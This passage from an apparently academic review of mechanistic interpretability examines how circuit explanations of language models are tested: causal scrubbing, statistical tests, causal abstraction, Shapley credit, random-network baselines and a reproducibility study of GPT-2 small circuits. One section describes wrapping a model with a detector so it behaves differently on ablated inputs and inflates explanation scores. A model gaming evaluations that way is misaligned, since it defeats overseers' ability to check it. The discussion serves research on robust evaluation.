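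In a second test, on heads that continue repeated sequences, the first hypothesis recovered 35%. The team revised it to let information flow through more routes, and the new version recovered 86%. Revising a hypothesis like this is a normal part of exploration, but a fair test of the final version needs text that the team didn't use while revising it.

The analyst must fix the hypothesis, the dataset and the measure of performance before running the program, but the method does not specify a passing score. One of its developers later said their biggest regret was having thought they could interpret the scores, and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A result like 95% would have seemed convincing, but the team had no principled way to interpret one like 50%.

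The method can also pass a false hypothesis. It cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. If the analyst leaves out of the hypothesis components that lower performance on the tested inputs, such as the negative name movers, scrubbing them can raise the score and hide other omissions.

### Tests with a null hypothesis

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) supply the missing thresholds for passing in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They state a null hypothesis for each property and test it at the 5% significance level, rejecting it if the data would be too unlikely under that hypothesis.

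| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the test |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of examples | Does not reject it |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Does not reject it |
| Minimality | Ablating a given connection matters more than ablating an irrelevant one, in over 90% of comparisons | Does not reject it for any connection |
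| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Rejects it |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one at most 90% of the time | Rejects it |

For the minimality test, the team adds a random path to the circuit and assumes that its connections are irrelevant.

They applied the first three tests to six circuits. Two came from networks compiled from short programs, and these passed all three. The other four came from trained networks. A circuit that continues repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one that completes Python documentation passed minimality. The indirect-object circuit and the later-year circuit of Hanna and colleagues failed all three. The team could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the later-year circuit, with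 little effect on faithfulness.

Both of those circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits, and were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. Chance is clearly a poor explanation for circuits like these, but outperforming random circuits is an easy test to pass.

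In the first three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit can pass because there is too little data. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 65% of examples, when the permitted limit is 60%. With 20 examples, it would outscore the model on about 13, which would be unsurprising at a true rate of 60%, so the equivalence test would pass it. With 1,000 examples, it would outscore the model on about 650, and the test would fail it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge not studying how often their tests pass a bad circuit. An analyst who pre-registers these tests should therefore also register the number of examples, and check that with that many the tests would fail a circuit bad enough to matter.

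The equivalence test also measures only how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit can therefore pass when its scores are far too high on half the examples and far too low on the rest, even though one that is always slightly worse than the model fails.

The analyst can fix every number in the table beforehand, along with the way of generating random circuits. Choosing which random circuits to compare against is a judgment, and it can change the result. Ablating the documentation circuit did significantly more damage than ablating random connections from outside it, but not significantly more than ablating random connections from the whole model. Oddly, ablating the indirect-object circuit with activations from altered prompts did more damage than ablating the entire model in the same way, though this did not happen when the replacement values were zeros.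 Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to evaluate it.

### Four axioms for a step-by-step account

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) requires every step of an explanation to match the network. The analyst divides the network into successive stages and writes a readable program with the same number of stages. She also supplies translations α, which turn activations into the program's symbols, and γ, which turn symbols back into activations. The explanation must satisfy each of four axioms on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

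1. If the program and the network both run from the start to any stage, the network's activations translate into the program's symbols.
2. If a single stage of the program starts from the network's own translated activations, it gives the right symbols for the next stage.
3. If the program replaces all the network's stages up to some point, the network's final answer stays the same.
4. If the program replaces any single stage, the final answer stays the same.

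The first and third axioms are included because small errors can accumulate. If each of 20 stages is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every stage satisfies the second axiom with ε = 5%, yet the program could go wrong at some stage on every input.

The first two axioms compare internal steps directly, so they are close to explanatory faithfulness as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it. Causal scrubbing compares only final performance after the replacements. Palumbo and colleagues apply the axioms to a known account of modular arithmetic and to a small transformer they trained to determine whether any assignment of five true-or-false variables satisfies ten given conditions. They argue that the transformer first reads the conditions and then checks the possible assignments, and they report that both accounts satisfy the axioms.

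The analyst has to fix the division into stages, the inputs, both translations and an acceptable ε. The analyst can then estimate ε by counting violations on test inputs and calculating a confidence interval. The translations leave the most room for judgment, because they differ for every explanation and a flexible enough α can do part of the calculation itself. The axioms also require a single definite answer, so they would not capture the effect of a head that lowers a logit difference from 4.0 to 3.0 without changing the chosen name. Palumbo and colleagues leave the analyst to decide whether a person can understand the program.

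### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose components A and B can each produce the right answer alone. The score is 10 when both are intact or only one is ablated, and 0 when both are ablated.

Ablating one component at a time credits neither, because the score stays at 10 each time. Testing for sufficiency credits both, because each scores 10 alone. An automated search like that of Conmy and colleagues makes each harmless deletion permanent, so it deletes the first component it tries and then has to keep the second, which gets the credit. Vickers's procedure for theories also depended on order in the example of the two passengers in the lift, where the claim that survived in full depended on which one the user weakened first.

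The 2022 criteria correctly reject the circuit {A} and accept {A, B}. The circuit {A} is faithful because it scores 10, like the model. It is not complete, because when K is {A}, the circuit scores 0 while the model still has B and scores 10, which is the largest possible difference. The circuit {A, B} is faithful and complete. It is also minimal, because once B is ablated, ablating A takes the score from 10 to 0.

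No circuit passes all three of the strict tests of Shi and colleagues. {A, B} is not minimal by their standard, because removing either component makes no difference. {A} also fails, because B reproduces the model's scores when A is removed, so the scores with and without the circuit are not independent. Their minimality test ablates one connection from an otherwise intact circuit, while Wang and colleagues allow the analyst to ablate others first. Two researchers could therefore both commit in advance to finding a "minimal" circuit and still disagree about whether A belongs in it.

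Another approach is to divide the credit. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint effort, gives each member its average contribution over every order in which the members could join. Suppose A and B would each produce 10 alone, and also 10 together. Whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 5. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) explains that this is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two scores are the sums of the separate shares.

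Those conditions are attractive, but the resulting split of credit does not show how the components work together. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements that can all give the same split.

| Arrangement | A alone | B alone | Both | Drop when A is ablated | Shapley share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
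| Contributions add up (ADDER) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues distinguish AND, OR and additive arrangements by searching for a circuit twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Connections that only noising finds belong to an AND arrangement, those that only denoising finds belong to an OR arrangement, and those that both find have effects that add up. In the language models they tested, OR arrangements typically joined backup routes for the same function.

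Shapley shares still require a threshold. If ten components could each do the job alone, each would get a tenth of the credit, and a 20% threshold would credit none of them. Calculating the shares also takes a lot of computation, because it requires a score for every subset of components, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) needs only eight scores because it divides credit among just the three signals that a head receives. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimates the values from samples. Ablating the 30 filters (small pattern detectors) with the highest values destroyed an image classifier's accuracy, which shows that the top-ranked filters matter jointly but doesn't establish that each one's share is right.

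### Which of the two did the work?

The backup heads in GPT-2 small resemble this example, since ablating all three name movers lowered the score by only 5%. But on a normal run the name movers copy the name, and the backups make most of their contribution only when the name movers are ablated. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls this preemption and contrasts it with overdetermination, where both causes act at once. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model, because parallel contributions usually add up to some extent.

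An idealised case of preemption gives the same four scores as the invented example (10, 10, 10 and 0). Any rule that uses only those scores must therefore treat the active component and its backup alike, and the Shapley value gives each of them 5. To tell them apart, an analyst has to examine a run with both enabled. Wang and colleagues did this with path patching, changing a head's output only along its direct route to the logits so that the change did not affect later heads. The name movers had large effects in this test.

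The philosophers' rules differ in a similar way. Ablating one component corresponds to Psillos's condition that the prediction must fail without the posit. Testing a circuit for sufficiency resembles his condition that the posit leads to the prediction, except that he allows the prediction to depend on the rest of the theory too. Under his third condition, that no available alternative could take the posit's place, neither A nor B is essential. The 2022 minimality criterion has the opposite effect, because the analyst disables the substitute before testing whether the component matters. Lyons would credit whatever the scientist actually used, which here means the name movers and not their backups.

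These verdicts suit different purposes. A selective realist is deciding what to believe, and a successful prediction is weak evidence for a posit if something else would have given the same prediction. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs a list that includes every substitute, or the behaviour will continue. Someone who wants to explain a particular answer needs to know which components were active when the model gave it. An analyst has to choose a purpose before choosing a rule. The analyst can test many possible substitutes directly, because they are other components of the network.

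### When the score becomes a target

When researchers publish a criterion in advance, people can also optimise for it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can be a serious problem for explanations that highlight the most important words in a text.

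Researchers use two standard scores to judge explanations that highlight words in a text. Sufficiency, in one version, is the model's confidence in its answer given only the highlighted words, minus its confidence given the whole text. Comprehensiveness is its confidence given the whole text, minus its confidence with those words removed. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

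Hsia and colleagues noticed that texts with words missing are easy to recognise. They trained a detector to spot such texts and wrapped it around the original model. On an ordinary text, the wrapped model gives the original prediction and explanation. When the detector finds that the highlighted words are missing, the wrapped model gives the original answer zero confidence, which raises comprehensiveness in the example from 0.3 to 0.7. When the detector finds that only the highlighted words remain, the wrapped model gives the original answer full confidence.

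On a set of film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of one common highlighting method from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model classified ordinary reviews exactly as accurately as before. With the wrapper, highlighting words at random scored 0.77 out of 1 on the two measures combined, compared with 0.37 for the best genuine method without the wrapper.

These results concern words in the input rather than attention heads, but circuit researchers also compute faithfulness and necessity by comparing a normal run with one in which something is missing. An ablated network can contain activations that never occur on ordinary text. A developer who had to meet a published circuit score could in principle train a network to detect those activations and behave differently when they occur. The network would then reach the required score without its explanation being any better.

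Automated searches often keep or delete connections according to their effect on faithfulness, so a high faithfulness score on the same prompts partly reflects how the search works, even when the analyst is honest. Pre-registration would prevent the analyst from moving the threshold afterwards, but it would not make the score independent of the search. An independent final test needs new prompts and preferably a kind of ablation that the search did not use. The analyst can specify both beforehand.

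## Proofs, and tests on networks whose workings are known

Even if an analyst sets every threshold beforehand, several conflicting explanations of the same behaviour may pass. On a very small network, researchers can test every candidate explanation and count how many pass.

### Several explanations can pass at once

Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what each part of it does, while others write down an algorithm first and then search the network for parts that behave like its steps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that exhaustive searches of toy networks found incompatible explanations with both approaches, even when the weights were random. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than one algorithm can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match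 different parts of it.

An invented network with four hidden units shows how this happens. It has two inputs, a and b, and should fire when exactly one of them is on. Each active unit adds its contribution to a total, and the network fires if the total is at least 1.

| Unit | Active when | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| P | At least one input is on | +1 |
| Q | Both inputs are on | −1 |
| R | Only a is on | +1 |
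| S | Only b is on | +1 |

There are 16 ways to keep some of the units and set the rest to zero, and six of them leave every answer correct. In two of those six, every kept unit is needed. One keeps P and Q, which together compute "at least one, but not both", and the other keeps R and S, which compute "a alone, or b alone". These two circuits share no units and follow different algorithms, but both are perfectly faithful and the same size.

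Both circuits fail the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues. With P ablated, the full network still works through R and S, but the circuit {P, Q} stops working. Only the set of all four units passes, and neither algorithm alone describes that set.

Adding minimality doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Niels and Iván point out in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* that a faithful, complete and minimal circuit can contain a smaller one that also meets all three criteria. Suppose component A adds 10 to the score, B adds 5 and C subtracts 5. The whole network scores 10 and meets the criteria, because ablating any one component changes the score. But A alone also scores 10, and ablating A leaves a score of 0 both in that circuit and in the full network, so {A} meets them too. An analyst can therefore either credit B or leave it out. Oddly, {A, B}, which scores 15, is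 incomplete but becomes complete if the analyst removes B. Both results arise because B and C cancel, as Drude's two wrong values did.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues think a network has no single correct explanation, because different purposes call for different descriptions. They describe an interpretability task by three choices: which questions the explanation must answer and how much each counts, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. They regard the best explanation as an objective matter once a researcher has made these choices, and they call the task identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest average error.

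In the four-unit network, the task of reproducing only the intact network's answers is not identifiable, because six circuits do so without error. If the task also includes reproducing the network's answers with P ablated, {P, Q}, {P, Q, R} and {P, Q, S} fail. Adding the answers with R ablated eliminates {R, S} and {Q, R, S}, which leaves only the full set. Before registering a criterion, an analyst could run this kind of check on small networks to see whether several circuits tie under it.

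When several explanations still fit equally well, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval. The full set is enough for predicting the network's answers, since any of the six circuits can be used for that, but it is less helpful for attribution, which names particular parts. A cautious analyst might credit only the units that appear in every passing circuit, but {P, Q} and {R, S} share no units, so this rule would credit nothing.

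### A translation that does the calculation

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, an analyst needs a way to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues call this an alignment map and require it to be reversible. The analyst runs the network on two inputs and translates a layer's activations from both. She replaces one variable in the first run with its value from the second, translates the result back into activations and lets the network finish. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should match the algorithm's answer after the same replacement. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements for which the two answers match. If they match for every replacement, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network.

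The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues already raised the worry that a flexible translation could do part of the calculation itself. Sutter and colleagues proved that it can do the whole calculation. If any reversible translation is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof requires that the possible inputs be countable, as texts are, and that the network be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Each layer must also keep different inputs distinct, and it must be possible to reach every answer from each layer.

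The idea of the proof is easiest to see in one layer of a language model.

1. The layer's activations differ for every sentence, so they identify the sentence. The translation can therefore recognise each sentence and write down the values that the algorithm's variables should have. It also encodes the identity of the sentence in every translated number.
2. When the analyst copies one variable from another sentence, she usually creates a combination that no single sentence produces. The translation back into activations is still free to treat this combination in any way.
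3. It sends the combination to an activation pattern from which the later layers give the answer that the algorithm requires.
4. Such patterns never run out. The combinations are countable, while each answer has uncountably many activation patterns that lead to it.

In the sentence about John and Mary, for example, the names appear in the order A, B, A, and the right answer is B. Suppose the algorithm has one variable for this order, and the analyst replaces its value with the one from a sentence with the order A, B, B. The algorithm now answers "John". The translation maps the mixed pattern to activations that make the network answer "John" too, whether or not the network used the order of the names.

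A criterion that allows any translation between network and algorithm is similar to one that credits everything a successful theory posits. Applied to Maxwell's theory, the latter would support belief in the material ether as firmly as in the equations. With an unrestricted translation, an analyst would conclude that the four-unit network computes both "at least one, but not both" and "a alone, or b alone". This verdict shows only that the network gets the answers right and has enough room for the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts this consequence for its own account of implementing an algorithm, and says it plausibly holds for earlier causal accounts by philosophers as well. It follows only if the translation is unrestricted, so a usable criterion has to state which translations it allows.

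### What learned translations can fit

A translation that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained translations of increasing complexity. The simplest treated single neurons as variables. Linear translations allowed a variable to be a direction in activation space, which is the usual assumption in the field. The most flexible were reversible neural networks.

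The first experiment used a small network that compares two pairs of items and reports whether the pairs agree, meaning that both match or neither does. With linear translations, the variable for "this pair matches" was easy to find in the early layers but much harder to find in the third. An analyst might have concluded from this that the early layers do the matching. With the flexible translations, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the most flexible translation reached over 80% accuracy.

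The team then tried to match the name-order algorithm to open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models had learned to complete the sentences correctly. The flexible translation nevertheless scored 100% on models of every size with random weights. It did worse on the two smallest models after training than before. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer translation matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training.

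The theorem does not explain the results for random models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Under the formal definition, a network that gets the task wrong cannot have a correct algorithm as its causal abstraction. The random models got the task wrong and still scored 100%, so a perfect score does not show that a network meets the definition. An analyst should at least also check the network's ordinary answers.

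Linear translations gave better results, with accuracy on the largest model rising roughly in line with the model's own success at the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards taking this as support for the linear assumption, but say they cannot justify the inference formally. The linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too learned some of the task. Other research has found that networks store some information non-linearly, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. An analyst who allows only linear translations may miss such variables, although without any restriction she will find whatever she looks for.

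Testing on new data may help, because the flexible translations worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A criterion could therefore require a translation to work on new names as well as new sentences. An analyst would first need to confirm that translations meet this requirement on networks known to follow the algorithm, since a test can't separate good translations from bad ones if they all pass or all fail.

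### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

It may be impossible to apply the rule "credit the parts of the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour", even though the rule is clear and anyone can write it down in advance. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how the work of finding various kinds of circuit grows with network size.

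Their results depend on distinctions that are easy to confuse. Suppose component 1 can produce a behaviour alone, components 2 and 3 can produce it together, and component 4 does nothing.

| Circuit | Every part is needed | No smaller circuit works | At least one part is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {2, 3} | Yes | No | Yes |
| {2, 3, 4} | No | No | Yes |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | No | No | No |

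Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit minimal if it contains no smaller working circuit, and quasi-minimal if it works and the analyst knows at least one part whose removal would break it. The circuit {2, 3, 4} is quasi-minimal, although component 4 contributes nothing.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a working circuit below a given size is NP-hard, even for one input. Computer scientists believe this means no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. The problem remains hard when the number of layers is limited, or when an approximate answer is enough, such as a circuit that is at most some fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest. Finding the smallest set of neurons whose ablation or patching changes the behaviour is hard in the same ways. If the circuit has to work on all possible inputs rather than one, the problem is in a still harder class.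 They think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that seem faithful on the tested inputs fail on others.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. An analyst can remove neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit works but fails without that last neuron. For a network of 1,000 neurons this takes at most 1,000 tests, while the number of possible circuits has more than 300 digits. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that automated searches such as Conmy and colleagues' find interesting circuits because they are well suited to this easier problem. If so, the circuits may contain many unnecessary parts.

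These results concern the worst case, for multi-layer perceptrons whose units are single neurons. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The results also leave open how hard it is to find a minimal circuit of unrestricted size. Some hard versions of the problem, including finding a small working circuit for one input, can be rewritten as logic problems that fast solvers can often solve.

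Someone setting a criterion should avoid promising to find the smallest circuit. If a search program stops at 40 components, nobody may be able to tell whether a circuit of 30 exists, and two analysts with different programs may credit different parts under the same rule. A claim about a small, named set is easier to check, because Adolfi and colleagues show that it is feasible to test whether a behaviour survives the removal of parts from a chosen set if that set is small. Ten components have 1,024 subsets, which a computer can test one by one, while the 26 heads in the circuit described by Wang and colleagues have about 67 million.

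### Networks with a planted circuit

To find out how often a criterion is right, researchers need networks for which they already know which parts produce the behaviour. One way to get such a network is to compile it from a written algorithm. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes Tracr, a tool that turns human-readable programs into transformer weights. The programmer knows which heads and MLPs carry out each step, and can compare them with the parts that a search program credits.

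Compiled weights look unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained networks to contain chosen circuits. Their method builds on interchange intervention training. Roughly, the designer assigns each variable of an algorithm to a part of the network. During training, a program copies a part's activation from one run into another and adjusts the weights until the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues added the requirement that parts outside the circuit not affect the output. Without it, the network could learn a second route to the answer outside the circuit, and the designer's record of the "true" circuit would be wrong.

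The resulting networks keep the circuits of the Tracr programs but are more realistic. Gupta and colleagues also trained a network with a larger circuit for the indirect-object task, and used the collection to compare existing circuit-discovery methods.

With a planted circuit, researchers can count both the planted parts that a criterion misses and the other parts that it wrongly credits. They need both counts because most networks contain many more idle parts than working ones. Suppose a criterion credits 95% of the planted parts and 1% of the rest. In a network with 144 heads, 26 of them planted, it would credit about 25 heads correctly and one wrongly. In a network with 32,000 connections, 68 of them planted, it would credit about 65 connections correctly and 319 wrongly, so only 17% of the credited connections would be right. An error rate measured on heads is therefore little guide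 to how far to trust a list of connections.

These counts may not carry over to naturally trained networks. The review of mechanistic interpretability gives this warning about findings on Tracr's transformers, and one likely reason is redundancy, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues prevent redundancy by stopping parts outside the circuit from affecting the output. A criterion that ablates one component at a time could therefore score perfectly on their networks and still miss heads with backups in GPT-2 small. Designers could include backup routes in the circuit, but they would have to guess which kinds of redundancy occur in large models.

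The designer of a planted network also chooses which components hold the algorithm's variables. If each variable sits in a single head, a criterion that tests heads has an advantage it would lose on a network that spreads each variable across several. Planted networks are also small, which may hide other problems. They typically perform a single task, while a large language model uses the same heads for many, so a component that looks inactive on one set of prompts may be active on another.

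The statistical tests of Shi and colleagues have the same difficulty. Compiled circuits passed them, but most of the circuits found in trained models failed in part or in full. Those circuits may include the wrong parts, or they may be correct and fail because the tests require a neatness that trained networks lack. Results on compiled networks can't distinguish these explanations, because compiled networks are neat and their circuits are correct. Researchers could distinguish them by testing a correct circuit in an untidy network, but they would need a more realistic way of planting one.

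### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The same mistake is easy to make with a neural network. If an analyst tests 144 attention heads at the 5% level and none of them does anything, about seven will pass by chance.

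Méloux and colleagues use a network with random weights as their dead salmon. It has learned nothing, so any account of how it learned to do a task must be wrong. They gave 300 film reviews to BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing its weights with random ones. Several patterns in the activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. They also collect similar results from other studies:

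- Maps of the image regions that matter to a classifier can still look plausible after someone randomises its weights.
- Sparse autoencoders find directions that seem meaningful in random transformers.
- Searches for circuits and for matching algorithms can succeed on random networks too.

Correcting for the number of tests would not prevent all of this, because a random network can scramble its input without losing any of it. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps different inputs distinct. The word "dreadful" therefore leaves some trace in the activations, and a probe can learn to associate that trace with bad reviews. The probe detects information that is present, but training did not put it there and the network does not use it.

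Researchers therefore also need to test a criterion on networks that should fail it. The no-miracles argument for explanations depends on how often inaccurate explanations pass the test. In the earlier example, 10% of the inaccurate candidates succeeded, and 75% of the successful ones were accurate. If 90% of the inaccurate candidates had succeeded, 25% of the successful ones would have been accurate, the same share as before any test. On the Pythia models, the flexible translations of Sutter and colleagues came close to this case, since they scored at least as well when the models had random weights as after training.

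Méloux and colleagues propose a test that an analyst can specify in full beforehand.

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
3. Make B copies of the network, give each one new random weights, and apply the same method to each.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

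They tried this with probes on BERT, using 20 random copies. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, though the later layers came closer. On parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

With 20 copies, however, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. A layer can pass at the 5% level only if it beats every copy, so a single copy that matches it by chance can make it fail. The failure on film reviews is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing. The model has 12 layers, and a standard correction for testing all of them would require a p-value below about 0.4%, which needs at least 239 copies. An analyst who registers this test should fix the number of copies as well as the threshold.

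She should also fix what to randomise, because each choice tests something different. Randomising all the weights shows whether the result depends on training at all. Randomising the later layers but keeping the learned word representations shows whether the later layers add anything to those representations. Shuffling the labels, so that each review gets another review's rating, shows whether a probe is merely memorising. Shi and colleagues compared circuits against random sets of connections in the same trained network, which tests whether the choice of connections matters.

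Random networks could also help an analyst choose a translation. The analyst might allow only translations too simple to score well on random copies of the network. This would exclude the eight-layer translation that fitted every stage of training, without assuming that the network always encodes information linearly. However, it would not show that an allowed translation is the right one.

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar". An analyst can credit the wrong parts of a trained network even when that network beats every random copy. In the four-unit network, {P, Q} and {R, S} both get every answer right, so they would beat the same random copies by the same margin.

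## Experiments that vary the analyst's choices

One analyst could credit {P, Q} in the four-unit network and another could credit {R, S}, and neither would be wrong. Real language models are too large to list every circuit that works, but researchers can repeat a search with different settings and see whether they end up crediting the same parts.

### Scoring one circuit in several ways

Analysts can disagree even about how well a given circuit performs. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven published studies and found that no two had ablated their models in the same way. Some ablated whole components, while others ablated the connections between them. The studies also used different replacement values, and only some treated the same head at different positions in the text as separate parts.

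The team then rescored the indirect-object circuit, which had kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the original study. Ablating connections rather than whole heads raised the score, and the median was well above 100% in the version that best matched the original description of the circuit. Ablating at every position in the text lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. Scores were also consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("When John and Mary...") than when the other name did.

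A circuit's score can depend on whether the analyst averages across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100% even though it matches the model on neither sentence. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives a substantially higher score for their circuit.

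Some of these disagreements arise because the methods test different things. Miller and colleagues studied a small compiled network that outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One attention head depends on each character's position, which it receives through a connection from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing and the connection appears unused, whereas setting the activation to zero removes the position information and makes the connection appear essential.

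Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods on this network. Their list of correct connections included the one that carries positions, but the methods used swapped activations, and none recovered the full list. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both the list and the methods, all three methods recovered the list perfectly. The connection belongs on the list if the analyst wants to know what the network needs to produce the answer at all, but not if the question is only what the network uses to tell prompts apart.

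### 15,840 specifications on one task

Mahale's study of August 2026 varied how analysts find a circuit as well as how they score it. It was motivated partly by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation covering the system's "general logic". A circuit would be poor evidence of that logic if a second competent analyst, using the same model and software, would report an incompatible one. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, had already called for expert-verified protocols for checking such results.

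Mahale used Miller and colleagues' software library to analyse GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, trying every combination of options for seven choices. Each option came from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective, which the search uses to rank connections | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Altered prompts that supply replacement activations | 4 |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
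| Threshold | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the ablation methods do not use altered prompts, so the second and third choices have 22 combinations rather than 28. This gives 18,480 specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these (52.3%), and the other 7,561 each yielded a circuit.

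A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement for the person overseeing the system. The main version classifies the circuit as mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible statements. Two specifications picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The maximum would be about 89%, if all nine statements were equally common.

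The most common statement, from 41.1% of the specifications, credited early layers and a distributed circuit. The next most common, from 28.5%, credited late layers and a sparse circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%, meaning that of all the connections in either circuit, 4% were in both.

That overlap is less surprising given how much the circuits differed in size. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 had 10 connections and 2,067 had 10,000, which is nearly a third of the model's connections. Even if a 10-connection circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one, their overlap is only 0.1%. The published counts imply that in about 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap could not exceed 4%.

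Size also explains much of the conflict between early and late layers. All the 10,000-connection circuits led to the same statement, which must have been the one about early layers because no other statement about a large circuit was common enough. These circuits therefore account for two-thirds of the times it appeared. The late-layer statement describes sparse circuits. The two statements conflict if both are meant to locate the behaviour, but few analysts would treat a third of the network and a handful of connections as rival findings of the same kind.

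### Holding choices fixed

Mahale calculated how often statements would still differ if every analyst made the same decision about one thing.

| Held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Altered prompts | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
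| Nothing, but the statement omits size | 57.3% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, and the statement omits it | 27.1% |

Of the seven choices, the metric has the largest effect, but more than half of the pairs still disagree when it is fixed. Circuit size, which results from those choices, has a far larger effect. Mahale attributes 78.8% of the variation in circuit size to how the ablation method and the altered prompts combine. The table gives results for fixing only one choice at a time, so it does not show what would happen if a standard fixed those two together.

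The 27% figure is an average across circuits of different sizes. Statements never differed for circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, but they differed in 34% to 58% of pairs of equal-sized circuits with between 10 and 2,000 connections. Published circuits are usually in that range. For example, Conmy and colleagues kept 68 connections for the later-year task. An analyst who reports a circuit of ordinary size should therefore expect disagreement in more than 27% of pairs.

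Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of connections. At equal size, the discovered circuits gave different statements in 27.5% of pairs and the random sets in 42.3%, so the searches do better than random selection. But this advantage holds only for circuits of up to 200 connections. With 1,000 connections, the discovered circuits gave different statements in 51% of pairs and the random sets in none, because a random set that large touches every head and MLP and always produces the same statement. Stability at that size is therefore not evidence that a circuit is good.

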